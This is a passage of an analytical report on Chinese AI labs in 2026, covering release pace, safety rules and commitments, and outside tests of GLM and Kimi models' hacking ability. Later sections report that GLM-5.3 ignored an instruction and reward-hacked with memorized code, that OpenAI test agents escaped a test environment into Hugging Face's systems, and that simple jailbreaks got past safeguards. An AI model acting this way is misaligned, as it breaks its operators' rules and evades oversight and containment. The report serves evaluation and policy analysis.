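The jump on 27 November is harder to explain. Neither 第一财经 nor 每日经济新闻 gave a reason for it. The rise had begun the day before, when Z.ai gained over 13% and MiniMax over 12%, according to 东方财富网's *港股“大模型双雄”走强，智谱涨超13%* (2026). GLM-5.4 had been out for four days by then and could have persuaded investors gradually, but it is unlikely to have lifted MiniMax almost as much as Z.ai. A cause that affected the whole sector is more plausible.

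The same problem affects cases that look clearer. 钛媒体's *港股大模型股高开低走，智谱震幅近20%* linked the trading on 24 November to news about Nvidia and a change to a Hong Kong share index, not to GLM-5.4. The jump in June came just after the US briefly cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's best models, which made Chinese alternatives more attractive regardless of GLM-5.2's quality.

### Investors and the pace of release

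The companies present speed to investors as a strength. In its half-year results, Z.ai told shareholders that topping a ranking at one moment now counts for less than the ability to keep releasing better models quickly and cheaply. It cited six versions of GLM in about 11 months. MiniMax named three forthcoming models on its August results call, and TMTPost argued that these models would matter more to its valuation than its revenue would. Promising models to investors also makes any delay bad news.

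Some releases also came at convenient times for raising money. Z.ai launched GLM-4.7 17 days before its listing, and MiniMax released M2.1 the month before its own. Moonshot launched K3 while it was completing one funding round and preparing the next. But Moonshot was already planning to list before K3 came out, and when a new model comes out every two or three months, one will often fall close to an important financial date.

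Z.ai and MiniMax released main models at about the same pace after they listed as before, which suggests that the stock market did not set that pace. Z.ai's average interval was 74 days before the listing and 67 days afterwards, a small change for so few releases. MiniMax averaged about three months both before and after. It took half a year to replace M3, although it was under pressure to catch up and had told investors what was coming. Moonshot's intervals grew longer with each release even as it prepared to list.

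This comparison can't rule out that investors influence how quickly companies release models. Venture funds may have wanted fast releases just as much as stock traders do, in which case a listing would change little. Models also take months to build, so a company can't respond to a falling share price by releasing a new base model the following week, though it can launch a nearly finished model a little earlier.

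Investors don't reward every quick release. Z.ai's shares fell 23% in one day in February after the company launched GLM-5 without enough computing power to serve it. They also ended lower the morning after Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 without benchmark results.

The dates fit a simpler explanation, that competition for customers mostly determines how quickly companies release models, and share prices react. Programmers can switch models in an afternoon, so a company with an old model loses sales whether or not it is listed. Investors probably have more influence over how much computing power a company can afford, and therefore how good its next model is.

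The falling valuation multiples may still increase the pressure. If investors expect each model's lead to last only a few months, a good release supports a high share price only briefly, and the company soon needs another.

### Financing pressure in the US

American labs face the same problem with much larger sums. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, and that its annualised revenue would pass $20 billion by the end of that year. The commitments average $175 billion a year, nearly nine times that revenue. Z.ai and MiniMax each spend between two and three times their revenue on research, though research spending is not directly comparable with OpenAI's computing commitments. Because OpenAI has promised to pay for computing years ahead, it needs its revenue to keep growing quickly.

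Chinese releases can affect the investors who fund American AI. After K3, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, according to Gordon, because investors doubted that American companies could keep their lead just by outspending Chinese ones. That loss is nearly five times Z.ai's market value when it stood at HK$1 trillion. If such doubts lasted, OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to raise money for data centres, and releasing a convincing new model would be the most direct way to reassure investors.

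Anthropic's shares now trade publicly too, and they closed at a record on 1 December, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念短线走高，MINIMAX涨逾15%，智谱涨逾5%* (2026). Before it listed, Anthropic was already releasing a main model about every 75 days, close to Z.ai's average. Its release dates over the next year will be a second test of whether a listing makes an AI company release models faster.

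## Safety work before release: rules, promises and practice

A company must test a chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public, but the official tests mostly concern what the model says, especially about politics. They barely cover downloadable weights or a model's ability to carry out serious attacks, so the AI tigers largely decide for themselves how to handle both. Two of them publicly took steps to reduce hacking risks in 2026. Z.ai (Zhipu) delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, and Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In the companies' own tests, both models were still much better at hacking than their predecessors.

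### What the law requires before a launch

The main rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. It covers companies that offer AI-generated text, images, sound or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Local CAC offices review the documents and test the model. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted filings for 302 services.

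A technical standard from early 2024, TC260-003, lists 31 risks the assessment should cover, in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government. The others are discrimination, commercial offences such as leaking trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions on these risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The limit on refusals stops a company from passing with a model that avoids every question about Chinese history or politics. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

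Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Readers or viewers should see one label, and the file should carry a hidden one that identifies the provider. The labels are meant to limit fraud and false news.

### Whether the rules reach weights and severe misuse

The Interim Measures exempt developers who don't offer a service to the public in China. Putting weights on Hugging Face, the American website where most developers download open models, doesn't by itself count as such a service. A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on those weights has to file, but an American company that runs them in the United States does not.

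The rules still have an indirect effect. Z.ai and Moonshot run public services in China, so they have to train their models to pass the Chinese tests, and the weights they publish usually reflect that training. Anyone who downloads the weights can undo its effects with further training.

The binding rules cover severe misuse only briefly. TC260-003 directs companies to watch for AI that deceives people or copies itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no pass mark for these risks. It grades models on their answers to questions, which would also be a poor test of hacking ability. A model could refuse all 500 questions it is supposed to refuse and still be able to break into a company's network if someone presented the job as routine security work.

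China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee and other official bodies published in September 2025, goes much further and discusses weapons knowledge, loss of human control and the misuse of open models. But it is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes a general commitment to stronger monitoring of AI risks. None of these documents sets a level of hacking ability above which a company may not publish a model's weights.

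### The promises of 2024

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Each company agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would keep the risk below that level, and not develop or release a model if it couldn't. It also agreed to publish a safety framework with these details before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

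Zhipu missed the deadline, and none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published theirs by the Paris summit. Several other signatories outside China, including the French company Mistral, also did not publish one.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. The signatories included Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data, and be open about what their models can and can't do. In January 2025, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, pointed out how similar these promises were to those of Western companies. But the Chinese text has no deadline for publishing a framework, which makes it harder to tell whether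 a company has kept its promises.

Chinese companies that want to write a safety framework have an example to follow. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a framework with "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings.

### What the three companies publish

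Z.ai has published some safety results. Its 2025 technical report on GLM-4.5 gave the model a score of about 90% on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, privacy and illegal activity. The test mostly measures whether a model recognises the safe answer, and a high score is weak evidence that the model would refuse a harmful request, especially from someone trying to trick it. The page for GLM-5.3, published a year later, lists three hacking tests among its 16 benchmarks, but all three measure how well the model attacks or finds flaws. The page has no results for refusals.

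Moonshot's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 described a more demanding test. Moonshot used the software tool Promptfoo to generate hostile requests, including attempts over several turns to talk the model out of refusing, and compared K2 with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. MiniMax's June 2025 technical report on M1 covered mathematics, programming and long documents but included no safety evaluation.

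Z.ai and Moonshot have had more outside scrutiny. CAISI, which is part of the US agency NIST, has published assessments of models from both companies, generally after launch. NIST reports that CAISI and the UK AISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to write exploits.

Anthropic and OpenAI usually publish a long "system card" with each main model, which includes tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. US and British government institutes both tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. But in spring 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing its model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Even so, a customer can learn far more about the risks of a typical Claude model than about those of GLM-5.3.

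### Safety grades

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for controlling extremely capable AI, governance, and information sharing. The table gives the overall grades from the two 2025 editions.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
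|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Z.ai | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba | – | D− |

Neither edition graded Moonshot or MiniMax. In December, Z.ai received the same grade as xAI and Meta, so the clearest division was between three American companies and the other graded companies.

One objection is that an index like this rewards companies for publishing documents in English. A Chinese company may have given the CAC thousands of test results that foreign reviewers never see. The institute partly accepted this objection in July 2025, when it noted that self-regulation and information sharing are less established in Chinese corporate culture and that Chinese companies already face binding rules.

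The objection is fair for the information-sharing grade but weaker for severe misuse, because the CAC's tests barely cover severe misuse and a company with good unpublished results could easily translate a summary. A better answer is to test the models directly, so that evaluators don't need to rely on what a company chooses to disclose. Concordia AI began doing this in November 2025 with a platform that compares Chinese and Western models on hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

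### Why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to test the model further and strengthen its safeguards. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters this was, to Wagner's knowledge, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

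Z.ai's own tests show the reason for the concern. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in software and prove that they exist. The other two tests require it to write exploits, which is harder and more dangerous. ExploitGym has 869 tasks, and the table shows how many each model completed within six hours. KrASIA identifies the Anthropic model as Mythos 5.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
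|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of the American models at finding flaws. It was still well behind at exploiting them, but it completed more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2 did.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai called the new ability "emergent" and said it had developed faster than expected, which is only partly right. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, and the model became better at exploiting them than the company had intended. This is a plausible side effect, since proving that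 a flaw is real often means triggering it, but a company could have expected it and checked for it during training.

### What happened during the two weeks

Z.ai evaluated the model with vetted security partners and limited its most sensitive hacking functions to them and to verified users. It also added safeguards meant to make the model refuse malicious requests but still help with defensive work. The company has not published a pass mark the model had to reach before its weights were released, and the model's page has no before-and-after results. Published accounts attribute the decision to the company as a whole and don't name a responsible committee or person.

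Under the Seoul commitments, Z.ai should have set a risk threshold in advance. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the model passed the extra tests or the two-week delay just ended. Z.ai announced the length of the delay on the first day, which suggests that it didn't seriously expect the tests to stop the release.

Z.ai delayed only the weights, and paying customers could already use GLM-5.3 through the company's own service. This order is sensible because Z.ai can watch for misuse only on its own servers. It also meant the delay cost the company little. KrASIA reports that Z.ai's shares fell 3.6% on the day of the announcement, but the launch itself could have disappointed investors for other reasons.

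Z.ai presented the model as a tool for defenders. On launch day it published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that GLM models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Axios reports that the company rated more than 1,000 of them critical or high severity. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone repairs them before attackers use them. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Two weeks is enough for a few well-staffed projects to make urgent repairs, but hardly enough for volunteers to fix hundreds of serious bugs and get users to install the updates. If Z.ai had reported most of the flaws months before the launch, the short delay would matter less.

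Chinese rules from 2021 encourage people who find software flaws to report them to the industry ministry, and forbid them to share details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese company can therefore warn an American software maker about a flaw in its product, but can't freely share the details with foreign security firms that might help protect users until the flaw is fixed.

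### Whether two weeks was enough

Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to Z.ai's announcement. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and its own test agents had broken out of an ExploitGym environment and into Hugging Face's systems a few weeks earlier. But Z.ai itself acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used or changed the model once they had downloaded it. The GLM-5.3 page recorded about 410,000 downloads in one month.

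OpenAI and Anthropic handle the same problem with lasting restrictions, requiring organisations to register before using the models most capable of writing exploits. Z.ai's restrictions on the full model were bound to end, because people who download a model can train out its refusals, and a partner programme can't cover those who run their own copy.

The best argument for Z.ai's approach comes from the Hugging Face break-in. When Hugging Face investigated, American models refused to help because their safeguards treated the work as hacking, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. With the weights, neither defenders nor attackers have to persuade anyone that a request is legitimate. On balance, the two weeks gave defenders a short head start but did little to reduce the risk after that.

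Nor did the delay lead to a visible routine, since Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 in November without any published safety results.

### How Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026).

Moonshot had noticed that its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as post-training grew. According to Andreas Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), a newsletter article on the launch, the company traced this to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between the first training run and post-training. Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

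Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That seems too generous. Moonshot may not have wanted an expert attacker, but someone chose to include security tasks in the model's reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for solving them.

The method is harder to undo than trained refusals. Refusal training leaves the underlying skill in place, so a user with the weights can remove the refusals with a little more training. Teaching a model a skill it never learned takes suitable tasks and more computing power. The method's weakness is that programming and hacking overlap heavily. A model that can trace a fault through thousands of lines of code, write a test program and keep trying until it works already has most of the skills needed to write exploits.

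### What the restriction achieved

Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a widely used program for running web applications. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts at each task. It succeeds if it makes the program run code the attacker chooses, with the software's normal protections switched on.

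Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81.0%, and a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. The cuts removed 9.5 points, or about a sixth, of what would have been a 57.2-point gain.

Even that small effect is uncertain. The three scores and the 85.7% that Moonshot measured for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash each match a whole number of tasks out of 21. If the test had 21 tasks, the unrestricted version solved 19 and the released one 17, a difference that could easily be luck. The test may have had 42 or 63 tasks, which would make the result somewhat more reliable, but Moonshot would need a much larger test to show that removing the data worked.

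K3 was probably so weak at writing exploits because Moonshot had not trained it much on such tasks. K3.1 Pro scored far better after more reinforcement learning on the same base, which makes distillation from Claude a less likely explanation for K3's weakness.

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison. It could have sought good publicity by announcing that it had removed hacking data and leaving out the 81%. Training a second version for comparison also took computing power, which Moonshot is short of. The company had commercial reasons to appear careful, but they don't make the numbers less useful. It was preparing a stock listing, negotiating with American cloud providers and facing threats of sanctions from Washington.

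### Moonshot's rule for open weights

According to China Daily, Moonshot also says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The company argues that hacking ability should spread gradually and that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

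This is closer to a threshold than anything Z.ai published with GLM-5.3, but it is relative, so Moonshot's limit rises if OpenAI or Anthropic releases a more dangerous model. Moonshot has not promised to stop at any particular level of ability, a promise the Seoul commitments would require of a company that signed them.

The comparison with closed models also ignores the difference in access. Anthropic can refuse requests, check who its customers are and close accounts. If Moonshot publishes an equally capable model three months later, attackers who could not get past those controls gain the ability for the first time. Moonshot's comparison with other open models is stronger. In its own results, V4.1 Flash was already slightly ahead on the same test, so K3.1 Pro probably added less to what attackers could download than its score suggests.

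Britain's AISI later found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later, in November, so the result is compatible with Moonshot's rule. It also gives a sense of how much hacking ability the rule allows.

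## What testers and users found after release

Outside testers found that the open-weight models of Z.ai (Zhipu) and Moonshot would help build cyberattacks unless the user stated a criminal purpose. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in August 2026, was about four months behind the leading US models. By early October, nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to it. In November, Apple removed MiniMax's companion app Talkie after parents reported that its characters had sent children sexual and abusive messages.

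### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, three weeks after the model came out. The testers wrote 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, such as planning sabotage or getting past a company's defences, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. The testers then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to stop a model from refusing, and used whichever worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

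The result was quite different when GLM-5.2 worked as an agent. CAISI gave it 10 tasks from ExploitBench, a test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model gets a flawed version of V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 had up to 300 turns per task and never refused.

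The 30 requests stated their purpose openly, but a request to build an exploit for a known flaw could also come from a legitimate security tester. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to recognise criminal wording better than dangerous tasks. China's official tests would encourage this, because they grade a model on its answers to written questions.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI had tested. The testers measured how often the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. The result is good evidence that GLM-5.2's refusals were weaker than the US models', but it doesn't show that the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

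CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers, but for these safeguard tests it used the public versions of the American models, with the companies' external filters on. Z.ai's own service may refuse more requests than the weights alone. The comparison still fairly reflects what an attacker faces, because an attacker can download GLM-5.2 but has to use Claude through Anthropic.

GLM-5.2 resisted agent hijacking well. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document to turn an agent against its user. None of 31 published attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When the testers used software to search for new attacks, it resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American models. This resistance protects the model's user, but it doesn't stop the user from harming others with the model.

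About a week after the release, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. This doesn't really contradict the test with 30 requests, because the testers stated a malicious purpose every time, which a real attacker has no reason to do.

### Kimi K3 in a simulated attack

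UK AISI and the American testers jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after the launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack networks, but it was much worse at both than the best US models.

In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Models earn points for 16 achievements, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. K3 reached the last stage in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable US models reached it in 20 on average. A model that succeeded 7% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 41 tasks, so K3 may have some ability to reach that stage.

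The table compares K3 with other models on the same test. The GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 scores are Z.ai's own, as Baptista and Chen reported them in August. K3's score comes from the joint assessment, and the rest come from CAISI's earlier report on GLM-5.2. That report gave GLM-5.2 a slightly lower score than the joint assessment did. The testers used different set-ups, so differences of two or three points mean little.

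| Model | Came out | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 21.4% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 40.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 78.0% |

K3 also attacked "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which the testers estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best US models step 28.5.

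K3 completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts. The two best publicly released US models had done so in six and seven of 10. But an attacker can keep trying. If K3's true success rate is 10%, 22 independent attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success.

Those attempts would be harder against a real company's network. The simulated network has no security staff, doesn't penalise an attacker for setting off alarms, and includes a working attack route by design. In a real network, the first few failures might alert the defenders. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

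### How far behind in hacking

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The institute's unpublished tests of models from the first nine months of 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in websites. Each model had five attempts per task. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. But only eight tasks were at expert level, so the tests provide much less evidence about the hardest work.

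The seven-month figure comes from "The Last Ones", a test network where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 and then stalled. UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks. A model might also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to attack with. At the companies' list prices, one full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro did not get as far as the others, but a low price matters to an attacker with many targets. Someone who runs the weights privately pays for hardware instead, which may cost more or less.

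A gap of a few months gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download anything as good. UK AISI cautioned that no one could predict from GLM-5.2's results whether open-weight models would match the big jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to matching it a few weeks later.

### Tests of GLM-5.3

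On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks so far and estimated it was about four months behind leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government technology agency, also tested GLM-5.3. On 30 October it reported that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores had risen by about the same factor.

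Anthropic published the most critical assessment on 29 September. In its tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance, so the two models performed about equally well.

Mythos Preview was by then nearly six months old, and Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos 5, which completed almost twice as many exploit tasks as GLM-5.3 in Z.ai's own six-hour test. Anthropic's result therefore doesn't mean that Z.ai had caught up. It fits CAISI's estimate of four months quite well, since GLM-5.3 came out just over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

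GLM-5.3's safeguards were a bigger problem than the comparison with Mythos. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Even at the 64% rate, GLM-5.3's safeguards offer little protection, because someone who fails can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed 87% of the time.

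At the launch, Z.ai had described several layers of protection, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). These included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights.

Anthropic has a strong interest in these findings. It competes with Z.ai for programmers, it had accused Z.ai earlier that month of copying from Claude, and it sells a restricted hacking model whose value depends partly on the lack of a free alternative. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's "lax safeguards" significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, but acknowledge that defenders can benefit from the model too.

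Nobody else has published a replication of the 410 attempts or the bypass tests. But CAISI and the Japanese institute support Anthropic's conclusions about the model's ability, and the security research firm Irregular supports its conclusions about the lack of refusals.

### Irregular's tests and the broken instructions

Irregular tested the official GLM-5.3 weights on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a way in, carry out a series of dependent steps and recover when something failed. It refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was the best result for an open-weight model in Irregular's tests.

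OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment, according to AsiaOne. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, and GPT-6 Astra is newer than GLM-5.3, so the results can't be used to estimate how many months GLM-5.3 is behind. They do suggest that the gap between the best US models and GLM-5.3 is wider on long attacks than on the single exploits Anthropic tested.

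The firm also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts that the researchers examined, the model had used code memorized in training. A model that has memorized the original program can find the change by comparison, without working out what is wrong with the code. Irregular had seen closed models do the same.

This casts some doubt on every test that uses well-known open-source software, including tests that make American models look good. Disconnecting the model from the internet doesn't help, because what it remembers is stored in its parameters. But memorization is less of a problem when testing how dangerous a model is, since attackers often target widely used open-source programs too.

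In another test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to write out code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to get the right answers. The researchers called this reward hacking, which means earning a high score by breaking a rule that matters. Z.ai's training could have taught the model this behaviour if it rewarded correct answers without checking how the model reached them.

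Companies that use GLM-5.3 for ordinary work also have reason to worry, because a programming agent that ignores a ban on remembered code might ignore an instruction to leave a customer database alone. Irregular did not test that, but it advises companies to check how reliably a model obeys restrictions before giving it more access.

The problem extends beyond Z.ai. In September, Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations of deception, hidden failures and attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. According to AsiaOne, Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, though some agents at American companies had.

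### Why nobody can recall the weights

If Anthropic finds people misusing a Claude model, it can close their accounts, change the filters for everyone or withdraw the model. Z.ai can do the same on its own service, but not with downloaded copies of its models, because they run without contacting the company.

Z.ai could delete GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face, but that would only stop new downloads from that site. People who had already downloaded the model would still have their copies, and the MIT licence lets them share those copies. Z.ai could also publish a version with better safeguards, which careful companies might install, but an attacker would keep the old one.

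UK AISI describes the resulting risk as "persistent and irreversible". The danger from any one model probably falls over time, as software makers fix the flaws it can find and newer models overtake it. But many organisations run old software for years, and a model from 2026 will remain useful for attacking them.

This is why a weak safeguard matters more in an open-weight model than in a closed one. Better refusals would also have helped less than one might infer from Anthropic's bypass figures, because a skilled user could have removed GLM-5.3's refusals by changing the weights, even if every trick in Anthropic's tests had failed. Stronger refusals mainly stop people who lack the skill or patience to do that, although those people are a large share of potential attackers.

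### Whether attacks have followed

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Anthropic on 6 October. According to *GLM-5.3*, a post on the blog of the web-hosting company Donweb, he pointed out that more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models.

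If GLM-5.3 had let any beginner break into a bank, there would probably have been signs of it within a month. The lack of such signs weakens the case for an emergency ban. The security consultant who described the Russian forums to Axios in June also said that many AI-written exploits and malicious programs found in real attacks "just aren't that good". Most criminals did not yet have the skill to use AI on a large scale.

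But the lack of known attacks is weaker evidence that a model is safe when its weights are open than when they are closed. Anthropic and OpenAI can discover attacks by monitoring how customers use their models, but nobody monitors private copies of GLM-5.3. The victim of a break-in usually can't tell which model, if any, wrote the code. Serious attacks can also take months to prepare and longer to be discovered. Lambert's argument will become stronger if another year passes without a known serious attack.

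In the summer, Saxe was already more worried about the weaker model, as *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* explains. Saxe argues that cybercrime involves many jobs besides writing exploits, and that private agents could help with most of them. A small group could direct a team of agents through the stages of a break-in, checking on them occasionally. If so, tests like ExploitBench miss much of the danger, because a criminal who buys stolen passwords may not need a new exploit.

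Others accept most of this but still oppose restrictions. An article in Lawfare, an American online journal on law and national security, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own and private companies' systems, on the assumption that everyone will eventually have a model like Mythos 5 on their desk.

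Better security is worth paying for whichever side is right. The argument's weak point is its assumption that delay is worthless. Defenders can't repair everything at once, so they can repair more systems if attackers have to wait a few more months to download a given ability. The time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 helped in this way. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

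### What defenders gain

Anthropic chose which defenders could use Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 is available to everyone else, including small companies and volunteers who maintain free software. Z.ai released the model alongside OpenVuln, a service that searches a project's code for flaws. A company can also run the model on its own machines, which is often cheaper than paying for Claude or GPT, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The company's code and any unfixed flaws in it then stay private.

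Weak refusals can help defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's test agents. An investigator has to study the attacker's code and work out what it did, and asking a model for help with that can look just like preparing an attack.

It is harder to judge how many flaws Z.ai's models have helped to repair. By 18 August the company had disclosed only 53 of the 2,436 findings on its launch-day list, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian company noze. Withholding details is normal while software makers prepare repairs, but outsiders could therefore check only about 2% of the list.

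Apparent flaws need checking because many turn out to be duplicates or harmless. In the CyberGym paper, which the noze article cites, AI agents produced 759 crashes. People examined these by hand and found nine real flaws that nobody had known about. Z.ai's list may be much more reliable, since the company has newer models and may have sorted its findings first, but a volunteer who receives dozens of automated reports still has to read them all.

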